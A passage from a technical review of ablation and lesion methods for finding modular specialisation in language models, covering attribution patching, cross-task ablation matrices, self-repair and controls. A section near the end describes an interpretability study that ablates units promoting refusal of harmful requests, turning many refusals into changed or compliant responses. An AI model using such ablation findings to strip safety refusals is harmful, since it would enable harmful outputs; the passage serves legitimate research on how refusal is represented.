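The formal tasks cover arithmetic, logic and computer code, and the social tasks cover emotions, beliefs, relationships and moral judgements. Han and colleagues used only pairs on which the model answered both versions correctly. They excluded a task from a model's analysis if the model got both versions right on fewer than 60% of pairs. Guessing would give 25%.

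The direct way to measure a unit's importance is to run the model on the original problem, replace the unit's activation with its value on the alternative problem, and see how much the answer changes. But these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million units in their MLP blocks, and the test would need a separate run for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

attribution of unit i = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

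The bracket measures how strongly the unit responds to the difference between the two problems. The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer over the alternative increases with the unit's activation.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.4. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8, so replacing the 3 with a 1 should weaken the preference for "are" by about 0.8. A unit with the same activations but a gradient of zero scores zero, because it detects the plural without affecting the verb. A unit with a gradient of 0.4 and an activation of 3 in both cases also scores zero, because it affects the verb but does not distinguish "keys" from "key". The scores are approximate because the gradient may change between the two activations.

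For each task, Han and colleagues measured attribution at the last position before the answer and summed the scores over all examples. They then selected the 0.1% of units with the highest positive scores, or between 1,311 and 2,523 units depending on the model.

### Results for the four domains

Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of units on both tasks' lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For two lists of 1,000 units, that means about 229 and 58 shared units, respectively. A program that grouped the tasks by overlap alone came close to recovering the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

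Both figures are easy to misread without a baseline. Two lists of 1,000 units drawn at random from a million would have about one unit in common, so an overlap of 58 is far above chance. Tasks from different domains mostly rely on different top units, but they also share some that are important for unusually many tasks.

Han and colleagues then ablated the top units for one task while testing the model on another. They replaced those units' activations with their values on the alternative version of the second task's problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The difference was clear in all six models.

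| Domain | Overlap within domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Loss on the domain's tasks from ablating its own units | Loss on other domains' tasks from ablating its units | Loss on its tasks from ablating other domains' units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
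| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The average loss of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If each domain counts equally, the loss is about 19 points within domains and 2.4 across them. The within-domain loss is still about eight times as large, so the general result does not depend on the weighting.

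The evidence is strongest for language. Ablating language units reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on tasks in other domains by less than half a point, and ablating other domains' units barely affected language. Language and formal reasoning pass the crossover test on average scores, so a single shared resource cannot explain this pattern.

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating units chosen for one social task lowered scores on other social tasks by only 7.9 points, while ablating other domains' units lowered them by 3.7. That difference was not statistically significant, and ablating social units did not do significantly more damage to other social tasks than to tasks outside the domain. Units chosen for different social tasks overlapped significantly more with each other than with other domains' units, but their 8.6% overlap was the lowest within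 any of the four domains. Working out someone's emotions, recognising a boss and judging an action immoral may not share much machinery. With only nine tasks, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

### Which kind of modularity do these results support?

The ablations are good evidence that language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning each depend selectively on certain units. Han and colleagues chose the units using one task and measured the damage on others, so the result is not limited to the examples used to select them. The evidence for social reasoning is only suggestive.

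The claim that the parts are separate also depends on how many units the researchers include. In the table below, the overlaps are averages over the six models, and the losses come from one model, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Units selected per task (%) | Overlap within domains (%) | Overlap across domains (%) | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 2.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
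| 0.1 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 10.2 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Some of the rise in overlap is due to chance, since larger lists share more units. Two random lists of 5% of the units would overlap by about 2.6%. But ablating 1% of units instead of 0.1% also raised the loss within domains from 18.3 to 29.0 points, so units below the original cut-off contribute to the tasks too. The loss in other domains tripled. The most influential units are therefore fairly specialised, but the larger group of units that a task uses is much less specialised. Han and colleagues did not test whether the top 0.1% could perform a task without the rest.

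The minimal pairs also obscure another kind of sharing. A unit that responds identically to the two versions scores zero, even if the model could not do the task without it. For example, a unit that helps to identify the subject of a sentence equally for "key" and "keys" will not appear on the list for verb agreement. If a physics task needs the same unit, it will probably not appear on that list either. The usual ablation would also leave the unit working normally, since its value is the same on the alternative problem as on the original. As in Chater's allergy example, the method therefore finds units that distinguish one answer from another and can miss units that the tasks share.

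Even within a domain, two tasks typically have fewer than a quarter of their top units in common. A domain could have a small core of units that all its tasks use, plus separate units for each task. Or its tasks could overlap in a chain, like the row of 100 units in which each task used a different stretch of 70. An average overlap of 12.9% is compatible with both arrangements. Counting how many of a domain's tasks rely on each unit would help distinguish them.

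Whether the four domains are separate also depends on the level of description. They are not separate at the level of layers, because most of their units lie in the same middle and late layers, although language also uses many early ones. The domains could also share attention heads, which Han and colleagues did not ablate, even if they do not share units in the MLP blocks.

There is less evidence for separate computations. The best evidence is the models' written output, in which one ablation caused grammatical errors and the other caused physics errors. These errors suggest different operations, but the published example is one model's answers to one question, about a rubber band left in a hot car, after 5% of its units were ablated.

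Han and colleagues also suggest that early language processing works out what the input means and later systems reason about it. Their ablations do not show that the language units they found do this early work. If reasoning depended on those units to understand the question, ablating them should have harmed reasoning badly, but it lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point. The units may do something narrower, such as choosing "are" over "is", while the units that process questions are shared by all the tasks and therefore missing from every task's list.

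Han and colleagues infer from the similarity to brains that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. They argue that brains save energy by using few neurons for each task, whereas nothing in a language model's training rewards this. If models become modular anyway, the cause may be something brains and models share, such as the need to stop different computations from interfering with each other. This is plausible, but language models are not independent of human brains as evidence. They learn from text that people wrote, and people may write about machines, feelings and sums in ways that reflect divisions in human thought.

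### Wording, subject matter and answers

Tasks in the same domain also use similar vocabulary, so the overlaps might reflect what the problems are about rather than how the model solves them. Han and colleagues checked this in two ways.

They first repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2 small, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It answered both versions correctly on 77% of language pairs, but on only 3% to 9% of pairs in the reasoning domains, mostly because it gave the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with more than four times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was borderline significant. The datasets and the method therefore do not produce the full four-domain pattern by themselves.

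This control is weaker than it looks. If a model gives both versions the same answer, there is little difference in behaviour for the attribution scores to explain, and the lists of top units may be mostly noise. The lists would also be short, since 0.1% of GPT-2 small's MLP units is about 37. A capable model might still group tasks by subject matter because this helps it solve them.

The other check measured the similarity of the prompts directly. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks using four measures, ranging from shared words to a network trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. The best of these groupings had an agreement of 0.39 with the four domains, half the 0.78 from unit overlap. Belonging to the same domain still predicted greater unit overlap after they controlled for each measure. The remaining effect was 0.14 standard deviations when they controlled for sentence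 meaning and 0.38 to 0.47 for the other measures. Similar meaning may therefore explain part of the pattern, but apparently not all of it.

Neither check controls for the answers the tasks require. The attribution scores are taken just before the model responds, and many of the arithmetic and coding tasks call for a number. Units that favour one number over another could therefore matter to both kinds of task without doing any arithmetic. Han and colleagues report that arithmetic problems in different formats, such as digits and words, relied on the same units, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Seven physical tasks and three social ones also share a prompt layout, with two solved examples before the question. If physical-social pairs from these ten tasks share more units than other such pairs, the layout accounts for some of the overlap.

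### Choosing units by their activity

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed the functional localiser from brain imaging. Neuroscientists use it to find language regions by comparing a person's brain activity during sentences with activity during strings of non-words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models 240 sentences and 240 such strings, and selected the units whose activation was most reliably higher for sentences.

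In all ten models tested, ablating these units damaged language far more than ablating the same number of random units. Ablating even 0.125% of units had a large effect. After a 1% ablation, one model continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but after the random ablation it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

The results beyond language were mixed. To select units for demanding reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard with easy arithmetic; for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Ablating these units had the expected effect in only three models for reasoning and four for theory of mind.

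These experiments could not produce a double dissociation between language and reasoning because, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, a model without its language units cannot understand its input and so fails at every task posed in words. Han and colleagues found that their language ablations barely affected reasoning, which seems to contradict this, but the two groups ablated different parts of the network, though both call them "language units". AlKhamissi and colleagues compared meaningful text with nonsense to select entries in each layer's output, which feeds into every later component. Han and colleagues selected units inside the MLP blocks that favoured one grammatical form over another.

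Hanna and colleagues doubt that the localiser found a language network. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even small errors in recording their values can ruin a model's performance. The localiser selects units with large differences in activation, so it is likely to pick these. A random set of units will contain few of them, so a fairer comparison would use random units with similarly large activations.

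A follow-up produced even less evidence of specialisation. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They ablated the 1% of units that responded most in each localiser, the 1% that responded least, or a random 1%. Ablating the most responsive units did not do significantly more damage than the other two ablations. On a mathematics test, ablating the least responsive units did more damage than ablating the most responsive ones. On all three tests of theory of mind, ablating the units chosen for mathematics did more damage than ablating those chosen for theory of mind, the reverse of what specialisation predicts.

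The localiser might fail because it measures only the difference in activation and omits the gradient, which the attribution formula includes. It can therefore select units that respond to false beliefs but do not affect the answer. The comparison was also small, with ten stories of each kind, and the arithmetic involved only addition and subtraction. These results are a reason to be cautious about choosing units by activity, but they are weak evidence that theory of mind and mathematics use the same parts, because a better search might have separated them.

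### Comparing whole circuits

Hanna and colleagues addressed a gap left by ablation studies that examine only the most important units. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that can reproduce most of the model's performance while the rest of the model processes a misleading input. They compared formal language tasks, such as verb agreement, with functional ones, such as naming a country's capital or keeping track of objects in boxes. They used five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

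They measured a circuit's performance with a score called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − fully misled model's score) ÷ (intact model's score − fully misled model's score)

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the intact model, and 0 means it does no better than a model given only the misleading input. Hanna and colleagues chose the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. On average, the circuit for verb agreement contained 0.7% of a model's connections, and the circuit for recalling the colours of objects contained 3%.

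The overlaps, calculated in the same way as those of Han and colleagues, gave little sign of a language module. The median was 15% between two formal tasks, 11% between two functional tasks, and 11% between a formal task and a functional one. Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks, and connections between those blocks made up most of the overlap. Removing the connections common to every circuit at least halved the circuits' size but lowered the median overlap only from 11% to 10%.

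These figures are very different from the 12.9% and 3.0% that Han and colleagues reported for the top 0.1% of units, but close to the 14.1% and 10.2% they reported for the top 5%. The two studies used different tasks, models and kinds of part, so the match may be partly a coincidence. But it fits the view that specialisation is strongest among the parts that most influence a task and fades as researchers include more of the parts the task needs.

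Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between a formal and a functional task, depending on which kind of task the circuit came from. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own cluster. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single units instead of connections.

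This is partial evidence for a division between formal and functional tasks. It does not show a single mechanism for formal language, since a circuit for one formal task typically recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another. Low faithfulness is also compatible with extensive sharing, because a circuit might contain nearly everything another task needs and still fail if one essential connection is missing.

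### Lesions not chosen by task

All of these studies looked for parts that matter to particular tasks, which can exaggerate how separate the tasks are. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, avoided this by systematically lesioning five models with about a billion parameters each. They deleted 25%, 50%, 75% or all of one kind of weight in one layer at a time. An AI model then checked 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms of aphasia, such as missing function words, unclear meaning and repetition.

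Damage to MLP blocks more often led to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while damage to attention had relatively more effect on fluency and on symptoms related to the sounds of words. But the differences were small. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The overall distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.7 percentage points, or less than one point per symptom. That distance rose to about 8 points when the lesion removed all the weights. The difference remained after Roll and colleagues matched lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so severity alone does not explain it.

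The symptoms also depended on which layer was damaged. Several symptoms involving grammar and meaning were most common after damage to early layers, while symptoms involving fluency and word sounds peaked with damage about 60% of the way through the network. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect.

This is a division of labour like the one between Plaut's two pathways, since every response uses both attention and MLP blocks. The design reveals such broad differences well but is poor at finding small specialised groups of units. If 0.1% of units handle verb agreement and are scattered among the others, deleting a random quarter of a layer's weights will damage them along with everything else. The weak specialisation in this study is therefore compatible with the strong specialisation Han and colleagues found among selected units.

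Model size may also matter. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging any single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so Roll and colleagues had to damage several layers at once.

The resemblance to human patients was limited. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' responses but only 10.9% of human ones, while difficulty finding words appeared in 0.3% of the models' responses and 22.2% of human ones. In people, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with three in the models. Roll and colleagues found that some lesions produced symptoms more like one type of aphasia than another, but only when they searched for such matches.

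### Lesions chosen by their symptoms

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) took the opposite approach and searched for lesions that imitate particular types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia tend to produce fragmented, ungrammatical speech, and those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of patients and healthy people telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. They also trained it to recognise the garbled output typical of broken models, so that they would not mistake this for aphasia.

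The search first ablated each attention head alone and ranked the heads by the probability that the classifier then assigned to the target type. It next ablated heads cumulatively, from the top of the ranking, until that probability exceeded 50%, then restored any that were unnecessary. Across 11 models, two stories and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia), it succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts. In one model, ablating 101 heads reduced a fluent Cinderella story to fragments, although the model still generated a statement that it knew the story.

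The heads whose removal produced Broca-like speech overlapped heavily with those whose removal produced Wernicke-like speech, which weakens the case for separate mechanisms for grammar and meaning. In a typical model, 54% of the heads in the smaller set were also in the larger one, and the total number of shared heads was three times what chance would produce. The two rankings of heads were even more similar, with a median correlation of 0.93, so if removing a head made the text more Broca-like, it usually made it more Wernicke-like too.

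The symptoms also depended on the prompt. When the researchers gave the lesioned models the other story and several new writing prompts, the intended type of aphasia appeared in only one of 184 answers. The lesions still did general damage, lowering the median score on 15 short comprehension and repetition questions from 8.5 to 4. Each search had found a set of heads whose loss damaged language, but the form of the damage was specific to the text used in the search.

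Another intervention worked better on new prompts. The researchers added a fixed pattern of activity to one layer instead of ablating heads. They based the pattern on the difference between the model's activations for patients' and healthy people's transcripts. The classifier found the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with one of 139 for lesions of the same models. The patterns for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia were very similar, and only a small part of each was specific to its type.

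The lesions failed on new prompts, which shows the value of excluding the diagonal of a cross-task ablation matrix, as Han and colleagues did. The diagonal holds the effects of ablating units on the same task used to select them, and a search will usually find units that matter for the examples it uses. When units chosen for addition also matter for logic and code, but hardly at all for verb agreement, the search cannot have produced that pattern simply by fitting the addition problems.

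## How the choice of ablation can create or hide a dissociation

The performance losses in a cross-task ablation matrix depend on what the ablated units do, but also on how the researcher disables them and scores the output, and on whether other parts of the network compensate. Any of these other factors can produce a double dissociation between tasks that share mechanisms, or hide one between tasks that do not.

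### Replacement values

Suppose a unit's activation stays between 4 and 6 on ordinary text. Setting it to zero removes whatever information its variation carried, but it also sends later layers a value they never received in training. That value may disrupt those layers on every task, which makes the damage unspecific. Mean ablation would set the unit to about 5, a normal value for it, but a thousand units all set to their averages may form a combination that no real input produces. Counterfactual ablation, the main method of Han and colleagues, gives each unit the value it naturally takes on the alternative version of the same problem.

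Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on one scale. They studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. For a unit that responds differently to the two statements, the dose is:

dose = (replacement value − midpoint of the two activations) ÷ (half of the original activation minus the alternative one)

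The intact model has a dose of 1. At a dose of 0, the unit no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it signals the opposite answer. The table shows the doses for two invented pairs of activations, assuming the unit's average activation over many inputs is 2.

| Replacement value | Dose if the activations are 3 and 1 | Dose if the activations are 3 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 1 | 1 |
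| Average over many inputs | 0 | −3 |
| Value on the alternative | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | −11 |

With zero and mean ablation, the researcher does not choose the dose, which varies from one problem to the next. In the second pair, the unit takes nearly the same value on both statements, and zero is eleven times as far from their midpoint as either value is. Setting the unit to zero could therefore harm a task even if the unit's normal variation hardly matters to that task. Two tasks might then appear to depend unequally on a unit only because the doses differed.

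Han and colleagues repeated their ablations on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with all three methods. Each cell below gives the average loss in percentage points on other tasks in the same domain, followed by the loss on tasks in other domains.

| Units ablated | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
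| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Every method did more damage within a domain than outside it, so the choice of replacement value did not create the dissociation. But it greatly changed the size of the losses. Counterfactual ablation did the most damage within every domain because it replaces evidence for the right answer with evidence for the wrong one, rather than only removing it. With mean ablation, removing physical units lowered scores by 1.8 points on other physical tasks and by 0.6 points on tasks in other domains. A study with 200 questions per task could easily have missed that difference. Mean and zero ablation of physical units showed little damage outside the physical domain, whereas counterfactual ablation revealed a loss of 3.6 points there.

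The comparison does not cover units that serve both versions of a problem equally, because the selection method leaves them out.

### Compensation by other parts

Later parts of a network can make up for an ablated part during the same run, which makes the part look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They measured how much each layer's own output raised the score of the model's preferred answer, and how much that score fell when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, although it should have fallen by at least that much because later layers also lost an input. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lowered the answer's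 score, also lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined the amount of repair as:

self-repair = change in the correct answer's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete, but it varied widely from one word to the next and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

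Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation, a step that divides the contents of the residual stream by their overall size. Removing a head often reduces that size, so the division leaves everything else larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct answer's score is 15, the ablated head contributed 0.2 of it, and normalisation enlarges what remains by 2%. The new score is (15 − 0.2) × 1.02 ≈ 15.1, so removing a helpful head has raised the score. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases after zero ablation of a head in the last layer of a small model, where normalisation was the only possible cause.

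They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues have since proposed one. In each of their four models, one or two units accounted for just over half of the total effect on the true-or-false verdict. Many later units pushed against the verdict even in the intact model. As Ahmad and colleagues reduced the dose in the main units, this push weakened in proportion and eventually reversed to favor the verdict. If the later units had switched on only after damage, their effect would have stayed flat at first and then risen.

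Of the 81 later units and similar components tested, 68 responded reliably to the dose. Of these, 52 opposed the main signal and 16 passed it on. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two new doses with a typical error of 9% of the response range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. On this account, the later units follow the same rule before and after the ablation, and only their input changes. That would preserve part of the subtractivity assumption, but the ablated part's importance would be no easier to infer from the final score.

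The evidence for this account comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers took another model and removed ten heads involved in retrieval, one at a time. Suppression by other heads fell almost to zero, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict, but backup heads also contributed more. Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) describes models that make predictions from tables of data, in which performance dropped immediately after a skipped layer and often recovered in later layers. In one of these models, performance typically did not recover when an early layer was skipped.

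### When either of two parts is enough

Redundancy can also create a double dissociation. Suppose grammar needs part G and either part P or part R, while physics needs only part P. The scores below are invented.

| Parts removed | Grammar score (%) | Physics score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| G | 50 | 90 |
| P | 90 | 50 |
| R | 90 | 90 |
| P and R | 50 | 50 |

Removing G and P separately gives a clean double dissociation, which suggests that P plays no role in grammar. Removing R alone has no effect. Removing P and R together lowers the grammar score by 40 points, and only this joint ablation shows that the network can use P for grammar.

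Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how backup heads compensate for removed heads in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". On sentences of this kind, the correct name's score exceeds the other name's by an average of 2.57. Removing the three heads that mainly write the correct name reduces this margin only to 2.29, because eight backup heads increase their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

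They also proved that single ablations cannot always detect a backup, even in principle. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation and gradient, and the same lack of effect when ablated in the intact model, so no score based on those measurements can distinguish them.

Testing every pair of parts would solve the problem but is rarely practical. One of Li and Subramani's models had 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, which form 705,078 pairs. Gong and colleagues instead start from a part already known to matter. They ablate each of the other candidates twice, with the known part present and with it removed, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows when it is removed. In the invented example, R's effect on grammar grows from 0 to 40 points when P is missing.

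In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablations. It worked less well elsewhere. Its ranking correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Severity, ceilings and floors

Two ablations may also differ in how much they disturb the model overall, which can produce a resource artefact. Comparing ablations of equal severity addresses this problem. Gong and colleagues used such a comparison to test whether any equally harmful lesion would trigger the same backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in performance loss, output change and network depth. When they removed these sets instead of the main heads, their method ranked the known backups no better than chance. The backups therefore responded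 to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model. The researchers compared each ablation with a disturbance of the same size in the same place but unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

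Matching severity does not help if a test is too easy or too hard to show the damage. If a grammar test is so easy that even a damaged model answers every question correctly, the ablation will seem to spare grammar. Nor can an ablation much lower the score on a physics test so hard that the intact model guesses. Researchers can avoid both problems by using questions of intermediate difficulty, or graded measures such as how strongly the model prefers the right answer.

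### An attempt to separate reading from writing

Some people with brain damage can write but not read, while others can read but not write. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tried to test for a similar dissociation in language models. A model counted as reading a written form if it gave that form a higher probability than one competitor, and as writing the form if it produced it when always choosing the most likely continuation.

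The first test was a search for forms that a model could write but not read. No such forms can exist among those the model handles as single pieces of text, because if the correct form is the most likely of all continuations, it must be more likely than the competitor. The test also compared the two abilities on different items, since reading was perfect on one group and writing failed completely on another. The apparent link between the abilities followed arithmetically from their success rates, and Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the claim that they were linked.

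Saldaña Ulloa then ablated one attention head, attention layer or MLP block at a time and used graded scores. To match the lesions for severity, Saldaña Ulloa used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each one shifted the model's next-token probabilities. This measure, which is not biased towards reading or writing, is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they change.

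One index compared how much each lesion damaged reading and writing by subtracting one loss from the other. This required a common scale, but a few lesions did enormous damage. In GPT-2, the largest loss in writing was more than 100 times the median. When one loss is much larger than the other, the difference is close to the larger loss, so the index mostly measured how badly a lesion had broken the model. Three versions of the index had absolute correlations between 0.88 and 0.97 with the total size of the lesion.

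Replacing the losses with their ranks removed this problem but made even a truly selective lesion hard to distinguish from chance. The difference between two ranks was scaled to run from −1 to 1, and with several hundred lesions, chance alone produced maximum differences as high as 0.96. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the index.

Another index measured whether damage to reading and damage to writing rose together across lesions of similar severity. They did in all three models, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.48. This seemed to show that the abilities shared a mechanism, until Saldaña Ulloa examined how the study calculated the scores:

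reading score = a − b

writing score = a − c

Here a, b and c are the log probabilities of the correct form, the competitor and the most likely continuation. If a lesion lowers a by 2 and leaves b and c unchanged, both scores fall by 2. Changes in a accounted for 96% of the variation in writing damage and 57% in reading damage. Without a, the term both scores share, the correlation fell to 0.13 by one method and was indistinguishable from chance by another. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew this index too.

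The study therefore provides no evidence about whether reading and writing are separate or shared. Saldaña Ulloa concludes that no two scores taken from the same next-word probabilities can isolate either ability. This problem does not affect every dissociation study. Han and colleagues tested different tasks on different questions, so a change in the probability of "are" in a grammar question did not automatically alter the score on a physics question.

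### Choosing the part

A search for parts that matter to task A but not to task B can find a dissociation where none exists. Suppose each of 1,000 units matters equally to both tasks, and the measured difference between the effects of ablating a unit on A and on B has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The largest measured difference in the direction of A will typically be more than three points. If the researcher measures that unit again on new questions, the expected difference is zero.

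Testing the chosen units on new questions is therefore an essential check. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) used 16 harmful requests to find 50 units that promote refusal in Qwen3-4B. Ablating these units reduced the model's preference for refusal-opening words by 64% on those requests and by 57% on 200 new ones. Choosing units separately from two random halves of the prompts gave sets with 47 of 50 units in common. New tasks are a harder test than new questions, because units specific to one question format are less likely to pass.

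New data cannot remove every selection effect. Even if two tasks share nearly all their units, the few specific to one task will remain specific however many new questions researchers add. To find out whether a chosen part is typical of what the task uses, researchers can ablate the parts ranked just below it. If ablating those parts harms both tasks, the search found a specialised minority of the parts the task uses.

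Next-ranked parts are also a stricter comparison than random ones. In eight models other than GPT-2, Gong and colleagues added heads chosen by their method to an incomplete circuit. The chosen heads improved the circuit more than random heads did in all eight models, but more than the next-ranked heads of the same type did in only five.

Ablating random parts is still useful because it shows how much damage to expect from any ablation of that size. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, removing 50 random units from the same layers changed the preference for refusal by only 0.2%. But one random set may not be enough, because random ablations can vary greatly. Saldaña Ulloa ablated the head most associated with copying in several small models, which lowered the copying score by 1.41 in Pythia-70M and by 0.47 in OPT-125M. Although the loss in Pythia-70M was larger, it was less than one standard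 deviation above the average for 24 random heads, while the loss in OPT-125M was more than nine above.

Shuffling task labels tests whether a pattern across many tasks could be an accident of how the researcher grouped them. Han and colleagues kept their measured losses but randomly reassigned the tasks to the four domains 10,000 times. The difference between losses within and across domains was almost never as large as with the original grouping. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not identify the cause, since tasks that merely shared a vocabulary could produce the same result.

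### What counts as losing an ability

The measure of success can mislead even when the ablation is sound. Liu and colleagues scored refusal by comparing words such as "Sorry" with words such as "Sure" at the start of a response. They also generated responses of up to 60 tokens, or pieces of text. By that measure, ablating the 50 units turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance.

They then examined responses to 520 harmful requests. The ablation changed the form of 80% of the responses. The most common change, in 296 cases, was from a standard refusal to a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Another 96 responses became ambiguous. Only three complied, all with a disclaimer. Even if every ambiguous response counted as compliance, the rate would be 19%, compared with 86% in the short test. The two tests used different requests, but the definition of compliance probably explains much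 of the gap.

Liu and colleagues conclude that these units control how the model words a refusal, not whether it refuses. A researcher who counted only standard refusal phrases would have mistakenly concluded that the ablation abolished refusal, and so would have misidentified what the units do.

Broken output can cause a similar error by making general damage look like the loss of one specific behaviour. When Liu and colleagues ablated 1,000 units in Llama-3.2-3B, the responses to all 12 requests that the model had previously refused counted as compliance, but about half of the responses were degraded, some with words run together. A scoring scheme needs a separate category for such text.

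### Controls for a cross-task ablation matrix

A convincing matrix would come with the following information:

- the intact score and the chance score for each task, and a margin of error for each loss, including losses close to zero
- results with more than one replacement value
- the overall shift in output probabilities from each ablation, and comparisons between ablations of similar severity
- results on questions and tasks that the researchers did not use to choose the parts
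- the spread of losses over many random sets of the same size, taken from the same layers and with similarly large activations
- losses from the next-ranked parts and from progressively larger sets
- joint ablations of parts that seem dispensable when removed alone
- the same analysis with shuffled task labels
- at least two outcome measures that do not share a term, one of them based on the content of full responses

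Han and colleagues report results for new tasks, several set sizes, three replacement values and shuffled labels. They do not report ablations of random sets, but the units chosen for other domains provide a comparison of the same size. This comparison is stricter than a random set because those units matter to some task. They also do not report joint ablations, so they cannot fully explain their smallest losses. For example, reasoning scores fell by less than half a point after they ablated language units, either because reasoning does not use those units or because other parts of the network compensated for their loss.

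## Dissociations between directions in activation space

Most of the ablations so far removed units, heads or weights. If two functions share all their units but occupy different subspaces (sets of directions in activation space), a researcher has to ablate those subspaces to separate the functions.

### Two functions in the same two units

Suppose a network makes two decisions at once, each with two possible answers. Let a be +1 or −1 depending on the correct answer to task A, and let b be the same for task B. Two units carry both values:

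unit 1 = a + b

unit 2 = a − b

Later layers recover a by adding the two units, and b by subtracting unit 2 from unit 1. The sign of the result determines the answer, which is random if the result is zero.

If a researcher sets unit 1 to zero, both calculations depend on unit 2 alone. Unit 2 is zero whenever a and b are equal, so both answers are at chance on half the trials. On the other half, both are still correct, so accuracy is 75% on both tasks. Ablating unit 2 has the same effect.

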